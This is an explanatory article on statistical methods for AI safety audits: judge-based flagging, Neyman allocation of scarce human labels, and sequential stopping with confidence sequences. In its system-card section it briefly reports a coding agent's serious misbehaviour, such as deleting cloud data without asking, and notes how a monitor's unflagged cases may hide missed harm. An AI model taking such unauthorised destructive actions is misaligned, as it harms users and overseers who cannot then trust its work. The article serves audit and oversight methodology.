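# Estimating harmful-output rates from few human labels: Neyman allocation, sequential stopping and credible intervals in AI safety audits

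## The problem: many outputs, few human labels

The harmful-output rate of an AI model is the share of its outputs in a fixed collection, called the pool, that meet a written definition of harm, such as giving usable instructions for making a poison or encouraging self-harm. Developers estimate this rate before they release a model, and outside auditors estimate it to check the developers. The pool may consist of the model's replies to a set of test prompts or of a month's logged conversations. An auditor's claim holds only for the pool. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats the pool's resemblance to what users will later ask as a separate condition that an evaluation has to meet, in addition to having a large enough sample.

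A pool can easily hold a million outputs, too many for people to read. Auditors instead score every output with a judge, which is either an automatic classifier or a language model with the definition of harm in its prompt. This costs very little per output, but the judge makes mistakes, and auditors can only estimate how many by having people read some of the outputs. A human label is one reviewer's verdict, harmful or not, on one output. (Reviewers also make mistakes, but for now their verdict counts as the truth.) Labels take time, and in fields such as biology they also take scarce expertise, so an audit may have the money for only a few hundred or a few thousand.

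### How medicine met the same problem

Medical researchers often study the side effects of drugs in databases of insurance claims. These databases contain diagnosis codes, prescriptions and procedures, from which researchers must infer who had, for example, a heart attack. They write an algorithm that counts a patient as a case when certain records occur together. Because the algorithm will be wrong about some patients, the researchers run a validation study, which Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, describe as a comparison of the algorithm with a "gold standard", typically on a random sample of patients. The gold standard is often a medical expert who reads the patient's chart. This is slow and expensive, so Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025), in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*,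 look for ways to stop reading charts earlier.

A two-by-two table compares the algorithm's decisions with the expert's and yields three measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the algorithm flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients whom the expert confirms as cases.

The auditor is in the same position, with outputs in place of patients, the judge in place of the algorithm and a human reviewer in place of the chart reader. The arithmetic is affected by how rare harmful outputs can be. Ii and colleagues use examples of diseases that affect between 2.5% and 40% of the population, whereas harmful outputs may be one in several hundred, or far rarer.

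### An invented pool

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000,000 outputs, the judge flags 1%. Of the flagged outputs, 20% are harmful, compared with 0.05% of the unflagged outputs.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 495 | 989,505 | 990,000 |
| Total | 2,495 | 997,505 | 1,000,000 |

The harmful-output rate is 2,495 in a million, or 0.2495%. The auditor sees only the right-hand column. The flagged and unflagged outputs form two strata. A stratum is any part of the pool that the auditor defines before labelling starts.

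By the usual measures this is a decent judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.2%. Yet an auditor who reported the share of flagged outputs as the harmful-output rate would give 1%, four times the true rate. If the auditor counted only the fifth of flags that are right, the estimate would be 0.2%, which is too low because it leaves out the 495 harmful outputs that the judge missed, a fifth of all those in the pool.

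Perhaps the judge is at least good enough for comparing one model with the next? Not when harm is this rare. Suppose a later model is ten times safer and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The true rate falls from 0.2495% to about 0.025%, but the share of flagged outputs falls only from 1% to 0.82%, because nearly all the flags were false alarms to begin with and the false alarms stay. The PPV meanwhile drops from 20% to about 2.4%. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which Ii and colleagues write for a disease of a given prevalence (here, the harmful-output rate) as

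PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

A PPV measured on one pool does not carry over to a pool with a different rate of harmful outputs. Sensitivity and specificity might carry over, but Ii and colleagues caution that researchers have to justify that assumption each time. For a judge, the assumption looks doubtful whenever a new model writes in a different style. It is therefore hard to avoid collecting some human labels on the new pool.

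### What a simple random sample costs

The most basic way to choose outputs for labelling is simple random sampling. The auditor draws *n* outputs at random, so each output in the pool has the same labelling probability, *n* divided by the size of the pool. The auditor then estimates the rate as the share of labelled outputs that are harmful.

If the true rate is *p*, a single label is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The estimate is the average of *n* independent labels, so its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The 95% means that if many auditors each drew their own sample, with its size fixed in advance, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

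Suppose the auditor of the invented pool wants an interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage point. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.001 and solving for *n* gives

n = 1.96² × 0.002495 × 0.997505 / 0.001² ≈ 9,560 labels.

Drawing without replacement from a finite pool saves about 1% of these labels, a negligible amount. At five minutes each, the labels would take nearly 800 hours of reading. The resulting interval would still be wide, running from roughly 0.15% to 0.35%, so its upper end would be more than double its lower end. Halving its width would take four times as many labels, about 38,000.

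The auditor learns very little from most of that reading. Of the 9,560 outputs, about 24 will be harmful, and the reviewer will agree with the judge in passing about 9,460.

The formula becomes less reliable with fewer labels. At 1,000 labels the half-width is 0.31 percentage points, so an interval centred on the true rate would include impossible negative rates. The sample also has about an 8% chance of containing no harmful outputs, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, wrongly implying certainty that the pool has no harmful outputs.

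### Rate, PPV and limit

An auditor may want to estimate the harmful-output rate, measure how reliable the judge's flags are, or check whether the rate is below some limit. Labels collected for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Estimating the rate requires labels from the whole pool, including the large part that the judge did not flag, while estimating the PPV requires labels only from the flagged outputs. In the invented pool, labeling 246 randomly chosen flagged outputs would give a PPV estimate of 20% plus or minus 5 percentage points, but no information about the 495 harmful outputs among the unflagged ones. A simple random sample of the whole pool is an inefficient way to estimate the PPV, because only one output in a hundred is flagged. It would have to contain about 24,600 outputs to give the same precision.

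This matters for anyone who borrows methods from medicine, because many validation studies there report only the PPV, according to Ii and colleagues. Hahn and colleagues also focus mainly on the PPV, and their simulated data contain only patients whom the algorithm had flagged. A method that saves labels in such studies may well save labels in an audit, but the auditor has to check whether it does so for the quantity the audit is meant to estimate.

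To decide whether the rate lies below a limit, the auditor needs only an upper bound, a figure that the true rate exceeds in at most 5% of samples. The number of labels required depends on how close the rate is to the limit. In the invented pool, where the rate is 0.2495%, about 1,800 random labels give the auditor an even chance of a bound below a limit of 0.5%. A limit of 0.3% requires roughly 30,000, because 0.2495% is much harder to tell apart from 0.3% than from 0.5%.

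### When no harmful output turns up

The upper bound is simplest to calculate when every label is clean. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur, who applies it to AI safety tests, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

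Kaur gives 299 clean prompts as the requirement for a limit of 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean labels, again from a random sample. In the invented pool, the rate is two and a half times that limit, so reviewers would expect seven or eight harmful outputs among 2,995 and would find none in fewer than one audit in a thousand. The rule therefore protects well here against false clearance, which means declaring a rate below a limit when it is not.

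However, even a pool with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, produces 2,995 clean labels only about 22% of the time. In the other 78% of audits, at least one harmful output appears, so the rule of three no longer applies and the auditor needs more labels to show that the rate is below the limit.

Any such limit also depends on what counts as harm. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event and therefore the rate. A stricter rule that counts borderline answers as harmful will produce a higher rate from the same outputs, so a limit such as "below 0.1%" means little without a written definition of harm.

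### What system cards report

Developers publish their safety results in system cards, documents that accompany the release of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports how the model responded to single requests that were harmful or clearly broke Anthropic's usage policy. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation, 94.67% (± 0.73%) of the responses did not facilitate the harm, so the harmful-output rate was 5.33%. On the claude.ai website, which has a system prompt, the harmless share was 99.53% (± 0.08%) and the harmful-output rate was 0.47%. The two rates for the same model differ by a factor of eleven, so the choice of pool greatly affects the result.

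Anthropic reports that the prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, which it lists. It explains that its grading is "deliberately conservative", so some responses counted as failures for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. Its account of this test omits the number of prompts, how Anthropic chose them, whether people or a model did the grading, and what the "±" stands for. The company's policy experts did read transcripts, but they did so to describe the model's behaviour in words. Anthropic refers readers to the earlier card for Claude Opus 5 for its methods. In that card, it refers them to the card for Claude Sonnet 5 and again reports rates without prompt counts.

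If "±" means the half-width of a 95% interval and the outputs are independent draws, then 94.67% ± 0.73% corresponds to about 3,600 outputs. The same table gives 96.34% ± 0.16% for Claude Opus 5, which corresponds to about 53,000. Reading "±" as one standard error would shrink both counts by the same factor. Anthropic may have run the models different numbers of times, or its calculation may allow for prompts that resemble one another, but a reader can't tell which.

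OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, does include counts. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model redo the final turn of each. An automatic monitor then flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI also says where the tasks came from, and cautions that the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it. Elsewhere in the card it warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. (Attack success rates, the share of attack attempts judged to have produced a harmful output, raise difficulties of their own.)

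But 0.063% is only the rate at which the monitor flagged tasks. OpenAI reports no human check of whether the 34 flags were correct, or of the 54,184 tasks that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI also gives no confidence interval for this figure, but one would have covered only the sampling error in the flags, not the monitor's own mistakes. The unflagged tasks are the larger worry, because even if reviewers had read a random sample of 2,995 and found nothing wrong, the 95% upper bound would still have allowed for about 50 missed cases, more than the 34 that the monitor flagged.

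## Neyman allocation: deciding which outputs to label

In a simple random sample, nearly all the labels go to outputs that the judge passed. An auditor can instead draw a separate random sample from each stratum and decide how many labels each one gets. Flagged and unflagged outputs then have different labelling probabilities, so the auditor weights the results by the size of each stratum:

estimate = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂

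W is a stratum's share of the pool (0.01 for the flagged outputs, 0.99 for the unflagged ones), and p̂ is the share of its labelled outputs that are harmful. If the auditor decides in advance how to split the labels and gives every stratum some, the estimate is right on average.

The estimate stays unbiased even when the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge produces less useful strata, so the auditor needs more labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strata based on a language model's stated confidence in its answers. On a test that combines text and images, all eight models studied were overconfident. Yet in simulated audits of one of them, GPT-5.5, the stratified estimates of accuracy had almost no bias.

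### Deriving the rule

Within a stratum, the standard deviation of a label is σ = √(p(1 − p)), with p now the stratum's own harmful share. If the auditor draws n₁ and n₂ labels from the two strata, the variance of the estimate is

variance = W₁²σ₁²/n₁ + W₂²σ₂²/n₂,

leaving out a small correction for drawing without replacement. One more label in a stratum that already has n of them cuts its term from W²σ²/n to W²σ²/(n + 1). The gain is W²σ²/[n(n + 1)], or roughly (Wσ/n)². If this gain were larger in one stratum than in the other, the auditor could lower the variance by moving a label across. At the best split the gains are therefore equal, so Wσ/n is the same in every stratum. With n labels in total, this gives

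labels for a stratum = n × Wσ / (sum of Wσ over all strata).

This is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. A stratum gets more labels if it is large, or if its outputs are a mixture of harmful and harmless. The resulting variance is (W₁σ₁ + W₂σ₂)²/n, the lowest possible for n labels. (An auditor who may stop early needs a somewhat different aim, which a later section explains.)

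Labels may also cost more in one stratum than in another. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, note that each stratum's share of the labels should then be proportional to Wσ/√c, where c is the cost of one label. If flagged outputs took four times as long to read, and so cost four times as much to label, their value of Wσ/√c would halve.

### The saving in the invented pool

Two simpler rules don't require standard deviations. Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels, and proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. The table compares how many labels each method needs for an interval of plus or minus 0.1 percentage point in the invented pool.

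| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | about 9,460 | 9,560 |
| Proportional allocation | 80 | 7,970 | 8,050 |
| Equal allocation | 1,945 | 1,945 | 3,890 |
| Neyman allocation | 400 | 2,220 | 2,620 |

Neyman allocation divides the labels in proportion to Wσ, which is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for the flagged outputs and 0.99 × 0.0224 ≈ 0.022 for the unflagged ones, so about 15% of the labels go to the flagged outputs. The reading time falls from nearly 800 hours to about 220.

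Proportional allocation saves few labels because its sample has almost the same make-up as a simple random one. It removes only the random variation in the number of flagged outputs sampled. Equal allocation does much better here, but only because an even split happens to be closer in ratio to Neyman's 15:85 than the proportional 1:99 is.

In other pools, proportional allocation can beat equal allocation. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, dividing the answers into strata by stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation and 2.46 under proportional allocation. Equal allocation put too many labels in strata that contained few answers. Neyman allocation, using the true standard deviations, reduced the error only to 2.41. It beats proportional allocation by a wide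 margin only when the standard deviations differ a lot, as they do in the invented pool, where one is 18 times the other.

The unflagged outputs should get 85% of the labels, even though only one in 2,000 of them is harmful, because each label there represents many more outputs. With 400 labels on 10,000 flagged outputs, each harmful output the reviewer finds adds 25 to the estimated total. With 2,220 labels on 990,000 unflagged outputs, each one adds about 446. Finding one more or one fewer among the unflagged outputs therefore changes the estimate a lot, and the auditor can reduce that effect only by labeling more of them.

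### Where the variance formula misleads

The 2,220 unflagged labels will contain 1.1 harmful outputs on average, and none in about a third of audits. In those audits, the estimated rate and standard deviation for unflagged outputs would both be zero, as with a clean simple random sample, so only the flagged outputs would contribute to the calculated uncertainty. If a fifth of the flagged labels were harmful, as expected, the reported interval would be 0.2% plus or minus 0.04 points. This interval looks more than twice as precise as planned, but it excludes the true rate of 0.2495%. Across all possible results, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 77% of the time.

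The variance formula correctly describes how much the estimates vary over many audits, and the figure of 2,620 labels is a fair measure of that variation. But the auditor has to estimate the variance from a single audit, which does not work with zero or one find, so the usual interval is not safe to report. With 2,220 clean labels, the rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit of 0.135% on the harmful rate among the unflagged outputs, or about 1,300 missed harmful outputs.

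### What goes wrong with a pilot

A second problem is that the auditor needs the standard deviations to choose the split, but they depend on the rates the audit is meant to find. The textbook answer, called a plug-in rule, is to label a small pilot sample in each stratum, estimate σ from it, and put the estimates into the formula.

Suppose the pilot consists of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs. There is a 95% chance that none of the unflagged outputs is harmful. In that case their estimated standard deviation is zero, so the plug-in rule assigns every remaining label to the flagged outputs. The auditor then gets an excellent estimate of the PPV but learns nothing more about the 495 harmful outputs that the judge missed.

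In the other 5% of audits, the pilot usually contains one harmful unflagged output. The estimated rate is then 1%, twenty times too high, and the rule assigns about 96% of the labels to the unflagged outputs. This error does little damage, because 2,620 labels would still give a margin of plus or minus 0.12 points. Overestimating the spread in a stratum wastes some labels, but this is less serious than estimating it as zero, because the rule then assigns that stratum no more labels.

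Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata, in which between 2% and 35% of the items were errors, and compared each allocation rule with an "oracle", an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations. Depending on the number of labels, the mean squared error of a two-stage plug-in rule was 4 to 38 times the oracle's. A rule that re-estimated the standard deviations after every label and always chose the stratum with the largest apparent gain did even worse, at 5 to 79 times the oracle's error. The error under equal allocation was never more than 1.5 times the oracle's.

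Morikawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, using a classifier's mistakes on a public collection of online comments, with strata based on the classifier's confidence. The label-by-label plug-in rule had 1.8 times the oracle's error with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. The ratio grew because the additional labels went to strata that the rule had already measured well, while the neglected strata stayed as uncertain as before. Even the rarest errors in the simulations, at 2% of a stratum, were forty times as common as harmful outputs among the unflagged outputs in the invented pool.

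### Allocation in waves

Labelling in several waves would seem to help, because the auditor can correct the split as the evidence comes in. Hahn and colleagues use this formula for the number of labels that a stratum gets in wave *k*:

labels in wave k = (all labels up to and including wave k) × Nσ̂ / (sum of Nσ̂ over all strata) − (labels the stratum already has).

N is the stratum's size in the pool, as in the derivation above, and σ̂ is its standard deviation, estimated from the labels so far. Hahn and colleagues instead define N by the data already reviewed, but in an audit that would keep giving more labels to strata that had many early on. The formula calculates how many labels each stratum should have by the end of the wave, then subtracts those it already has. Suppose the first wave put 100 labels in each stratum of the invented pool and the second has 500. With the correct standard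 deviations, the formula would assign 7 new labels to the flagged outputs and 493 to the unflagged ones.

But if the first 100 unflagged labels are clean, σ̂ is zero and the formula gives that stratum −100 labels, which in practice means none. The next wave then adds no evidence about the stratum, so σ̂ stays at zero in every later wave. Hahn and colleagues warn of this and recommend a minimum number of labels per stratum in each wave. Their simulations used batches of 100 with a minimum of 10.

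A minimum of 10 unflagged outputs per wave is too few when harm is very rare. In the invented pool, the auditor would label 260 unflagged outputs over 26 waves, with an 88% chance that none of them would be harmful. The minimum ensures that the auditor keeps sampling the unflagged stratum, but they would need to label about 2,000 outputs there to expect one harmful output.

Hahn and colleagues also suggest replacing the standard deviation in early waves with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. With yes-or-no labels this makes the problem worse, because the median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half the labels in a stratum agree. Even the flagged outputs, a fifth of which are harmful, would appear to have no spread.

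### Pseudo-counts and posterior sampling

A better fix is to prevent estimates of zero. Choi and colleagues do this in a two-stage design by adding half a harmful output and half a harmless one to the pilot counts in each stratum. With *x* harmful outputs among *m* pilot labels, the estimated rate becomes (x + ½)/(m + 1). A pilot of 100 with no harmful outputs then gives 0.5% instead of zero, and about 95% of the remaining labels go to the unflagged outputs.

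Choi and colleagues also change the final estimate. Averaging all the labels in a stratum would give a biased result, because the pilot's results affect how many more outputs the auditor labels. If the pilot contains no harmful outputs, the auditor labels few or no more and the low average stands, but if it contains one, the auditor labels many more, which pulls the high average down. With this averaging and the plug-in rule, the estimated rate among unflagged outputs in the invented pool would average less than a tenth of the true rate over many audits. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by adding the harmful outputs found in the pilot as a known count, then estimating the rest of the stratum from the second-stage labels alone.

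With both changes, a pilot of 100 per stratum and 2,620 labels in total, the interval for the invented pool would typically be plus or minus 0.11 points, close to the ideal 0.10. Choi and colleagues used pilots of only 10. In the invented pool, a pilot of that size that found no harmful outputs would give an estimated rate of 4.5%, ninety times the true rate. This overestimate would move the split most of the way towards proportional allocation and widen the interval to about plus or minus 0.14 points, still narrower than the 0.18 under proportional allocation.

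Morikawa and colleagues propose posterior sampling, which accounts for uncertainty about each stratum's standard deviation. The auditor starts with a prior guess at each stratum's variance and decides how many observations that guess should count for. Combining the guess with the labels so far gives a posterior distribution, which describes how probable different values of the variance are. Before each new label, the algorithm draws one variance at random from each stratum's posterior, uses it as σ² in the gain W²σ²/[n(n + 1)], and picks the stratum with the largest gain. A stratum with few labels has a wide posterior, so it will sometimes produce a high draw and receive another label.

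In simulations with five strata and yes-or-no outcomes, the mean squared error of this method, TS-Neyman, never exceeded 1.15 times the oracle's. On the online comments, the oracle allocated 703 of 2,000 labels to the stratum where the classifier was least confident, TS-Neyman allocated 695, and the label-by-label plug-in rule allocated 1,506.

The method would probably work with harm as rare as in the invented pool, though mainly because of the prior. If the auditor's guess is a variance of 0.25 with the weight of two observations, one of the settings that Morikawa and colleagues tried, then after 100 clean labels the typical draw is about 0.005. That is ten times the true variance and almost the same as the pseudo-count gives. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the split approaches Neyman's as the number of labels grows, but a stratum with one harmful output per 2,000 labels is far from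 that limit. Their method also assumes that each label arrives before the algorithm chooses the next output, whereas reviewers usually work in batches. They recommend combining it with a minimum quota for each stratum, because an allocation that minimises the overall variance can neglect small groups that matter for safety.

An auditor who divides the pool by, say, policy area and language may have a hundred strata instead of two. The pilot in each stratum is then tiny, so it helps to use data from the other strata when estimating its variance. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* on a related problem, where the scarce resource is repeated runs of a model on benchmark tasks. Each task is a stratum, and a task that the model always passes or always fails in the pilot gets an estimated variance of zero.

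Even with settings tuned in hindsight, the plug-in rule reduced the variance by only 6% to 9% compared with giving each task the same number of runs. A hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses the results on all tasks to improve the estimate for each, reduced it by 13% to 34% and had a lower average error than an adapted version of TS-Neyman. With perfect knowledge of the tasks' variances, the reduction would have been about 60%.

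### Comparison with an even split

Economists face the same choice when they divide people between the treatment and control arms of an experiment. The variance of the estimated effect has the same form as the stratified variance above, with σ in place of Wσ. In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022), Cai and Rafi ask when a plug-in rule does worse than putting half the people in each arm. Earlier theory assumed that the pilot grows with the main study, but Cai and Rafi keep its size fixed, so its errors don't vanish as the main study grows.

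They find that the even split does better when the two standard deviations are close enough. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, their ratio must be between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. The range is wider if the outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that much of their variance comes from rare extreme values. For one heavy-tailed distribution, the even split was still better at ratios from 0.50 to 2.15 after a pilot of 50.

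Cai and Rafi also analysed data from a savings experiment in the Philippines with 1,777 participants. In one comparison the standard deviations differed by a factor of three, which ought to favour Neyman allocation. But the kurtosis was so high that the plug-in rule would have needed a pilot of about 475 people to beat an even split. Two other comparisons would have needed pilots of more than 900.

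Similar standard deviations are less of a concern for an auditor than high kurtosis, because the judge is meant to create strata that differ. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and between 67 and 310 in the savings data. For a yes-or-no label, it is 1/[p(1 − p)] − 3, which is about 3 for the flagged outputs in the invented pool and almost 2,000 for the unflagged ones.

The possible loss from Neyman allocation is also larger than the possible gain. With two strata, a perfect Neyman allocation can at most halve the variance of an even split, while Cai and Rafi prove that the loss from a bad pilot has no upper limit. In the invented pool, an even split needs 3,890 labels instead of 2,620, a moderate increase that avoids depending on a pilot.

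Cai and Rafi tried several ways to pull the estimated split back towards an even one. The best in their simulations was to raise the ratio of the estimated standard deviations to a power below one. That would not help with a clean pilot, because a ratio of zero remains zero. In that case, their plug-in rule reverts to an even split.

### Switching only when the gain looks large enough

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar caution to health records. Reviewers read the charts of all patients the algorithm flagged. The researchers divide the other patients into five strata by predicted risk, and reviewers read a random pilot sample of their charts. Using the same half pseudo-counts, the researchers then project the variance if the unread charts are sampled by simple random sampling or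 by Neyman allocation. They switch to Neyman allocation only if the variance under simple random sampling is more than 1.10 times the variance under Neyman allocation.

This design has a safe fallback. If the pilot contains no missed cases, the estimated rates in the five strata are all similar and the projected gain is close to zero, so the researchers continue with a simple random sample.

But the gains were small. In simulations where predicted risk was a strong guide to the missed cases, the error and the width of the intervals were about 4% lower than with simple random sampling. When predicted risk was uninformative, the two methods performed about equally. Tang and colleagues then ran 500 simulated validation studies on the records of breast cancer patients, for recurrence within three, four and five years. The rule switched to Neyman allocation in 12%, 23% and 46% of the studies,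 respectively. The error was slightly lower for the four-year outcome but mostly slightly higher for the other two.

Even if the true rates had been known, Neyman allocation would have gained little in these data, because the variance under simple random sampling would have been only 1.08 to 1.24 times as large. The pilot also provided little information about the rates. About 1.7% of the unflagged patients had a recurrence within three years, so 75 pilot charts would contain only one or two recurrences across five strata.

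In the invented pool, copying the first step would take more labels than a simple random sample, because the auditor would have to read all 10,000 flagged outputs plus the 1,880 unflagged ones needed for the same precision. The second step, grouping the unflagged outputs by the judge's score, is more promising if the score predicts well which harmful outputs the judge missed. A later section returns to it.

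### Guessing instead of piloting

When harm is this rare, the auditor may do better to skip the pilot and base the split on a guess at each stratum's rate, taken for example from an audit of the previous model. The split depends on the square root of the rate, so the guess can be rough. If the auditor of the invented pool guessed the unflagged rate too high or too low by a factor of four, the audit would need about 2,790 labels instead of 2,620. An error by a factor of 100 would roughly double the number. Because the auditor fixes the split before labelling starts, the ordinary stratified estimate remains unbiased.

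## Sequential stopping: when enough outputs have been labelled

The label counts so far assume that the auditor chooses a number before labelling starts and stops there. In practice labels arrive in batches, and an auditor would like to stop as soon as there are enough to answer the question. Suppose an auditor planned to use 2,995 clean labels to show that a pool's rate is below 0.1%, but found one harmful output among them. With one harmful output, the ordinary 95% upper bound falls below 0.1% at about 4,740 labels, so the obvious step is to label another 1,745 outputs and check again. If a second harmful output turns up, the bound doesn't fall below 0.1% until about 6,290 labels, and after a third, until about 7,750.

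Each of these bounds is valid for an auditor who chose that sample size in advance. An auditor who tries them in turn, stopping at the first that clears the pool, has several chances to clear it. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, any clearance is false. The probability of a false clearance is then 5% if the auditor stops at 2,995 labels whatever the result, but rises to 7.6% with a second attempt, 9.4% with a third and 10.8% with a fourth.

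### What repeated looks do to a 95% interval

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969 for tests at the 5% level, which amount to checking whether a 95% interval contains the true value. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figures for 10 and 20 looks, and *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer list. Both sets of figures assume normally distributed measurements.

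| Looks at the data | Chance that at least one 95% interval misses the truth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Each additional look raises the chance of error by less than 5 percentage points because successive samples share most of their data. But the chance keeps growing, so an auditor who continues labelling and checking indefinitely is certain to see an interval that excludes the true rate.

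With yes-or-no data, repeated looks raise the error rate slightly less at first, because a small sample has few possible results. Ludbrook gives an error rate of 10.7% after 20 looks and 22.7% after 100, with a look after every observation. Errors are more common in longer runs. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated 10,000 series of yes-or-no observations and followed the 95% interval from the 100th observation to the 4,000th. The interval excluded the true rate at some point in 41% to 43% of the series, depending on that rate. In a similar simulation with normal data, 27% of the series produced two 95% intervals that did not overlap.

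Researchers who stop this way are not necessarily trying to cheat. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. It also quotes a researcher who disavowed her own well-known finding and recalled that adding subjects in small groups had "seemed like saving money". An auditor with a limited labelling budget has the same motive to save money.

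### Planning the looks in advance

An auditor who can say beforehand how many times they will test the results can keep the overall error at 5% simply by using a stricter significance level for each test. Pocock calculates that this level is 1.58% for five tests, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for 20. His example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma with five planned analyses. At the last analysis, 34% of patients had responded to one combination and 53% to the other. This difference would have been significant at 5% in a single test, but it missed the 1.58% level, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

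The same idea works for rare harm, but the levels have to come from exact counts rather than the normal distribution. For example, an auditor could allow two chances to clear the 0.1% limit, one after about 3,430 labels if no output is harmful and another after about 5,270 if exactly one is. This keeps the total risk of false clearance at 5%. Because of the second chance, an audit that finds no harmful outputs needs 15% more labels than under the rule of three.

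The drawback is that the auditor must keep to the plan. If a client pays for another batch or a reviewer falls ill, the number of looks changes and the guarantee no longer holds. An auditor who wants to be able to stop at any moment, for any reason, needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one computed after each label, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid.

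### Ville's inequality

An easy way to understand these intervals is to imagine a gambler who doubts that the pool's rate is *p*. The gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on each label before the reviewer gives it, at odds that are fair if the rate is *p*. The gambler can bet any amount they have but can't borrow, so their wealth never falls below zero.

If the rate is *p*, no way of betting or stopping can raise the gambler's average wealth above the original dollar. Suppose many such gamblers all stop as soon as they have 20 dollars. If more than 5% of them reached that amount, the average wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar, which is impossible at fair odds. So at most 5% ever reach 20 dollars, however long they play. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality and published in 1939.

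The auditor can therefore treat the gambler's wealth as evidence against the rate *p*, and reject *p* when the wealth reaches 20. Checking after every label doesn't raise the risk of rejecting a true *p* above 5%, because that limit covers the wealth reaching 20 at any point.

One way to bet is to name a rival rate *q*. A harmful label then multiplies the wealth by q/p, and a harmless one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). These odds are fair, because if the rate is *p* the average multiplier is

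p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

After *k* labels, of which *s* are harmful, the wealth is

qˢ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ˢ / [pˢ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˢ].

This is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the labels are under *q* and under *p*. Ramdas and colleagues explain that if *q* is the true rate, no other bet has a higher expected growth rate. The auditor does not know the true rate, but can divide the dollar among many possible rates. The total wealth is then the average of their likelihood ratios, weighted by the share of the dollar placed on each, and the game stays fair. The auditor has to choose the division before seeing the labels, because picking the winning bet afterwards would bring a profit even if *p* were the true rate.

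### Lai's band

The statistician Tze Leung Lai derived a confidence sequence for yes-or-no data, among other kinds, in *On Confidence Sequences* (1976). It corresponds to spreading the dollar evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the likelihood over these rates gives

∫₀¹ qˢ(1 − q)ᵏ⁻ˢ dq = s!(k − s)!/(k + 1)!.

To turn this into the gambler's wealth, divide it by the likelihood at *p*. If b(k, p, s) is the binomial probability of exactly *s* harmful outputs among *k* labels,

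b(k, p, s) = [k!/(s!(k − s)!)] × pˢ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˢ,

then the wealth simplifies to

wealth = 1/[(k + 1) × b(k, p, s)].

By Ville's inequality, if *p* is the true rate, the chance that this ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor therefore keeps every rate for which the wealth is still below 1/α, which means every *p* with

(k + 1) × b(k, p, s) > α.

These rates form an interval, and Hahn and colleagues find its ends by replacing ">" with "=" and solving for *p*. The formula can also be explained without gamblers. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, each count from 0 to *k* has probability 1/(k + 1). The band drops a rate once the probability of the observed count under that rate is at most α times this value.

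In Pace and Salvan's simulations with normal data, 95% bands of this type, built with various weightings, excluded the true value at some point in at most 3.8% of the series, compared with 54% for ordinary intervals.

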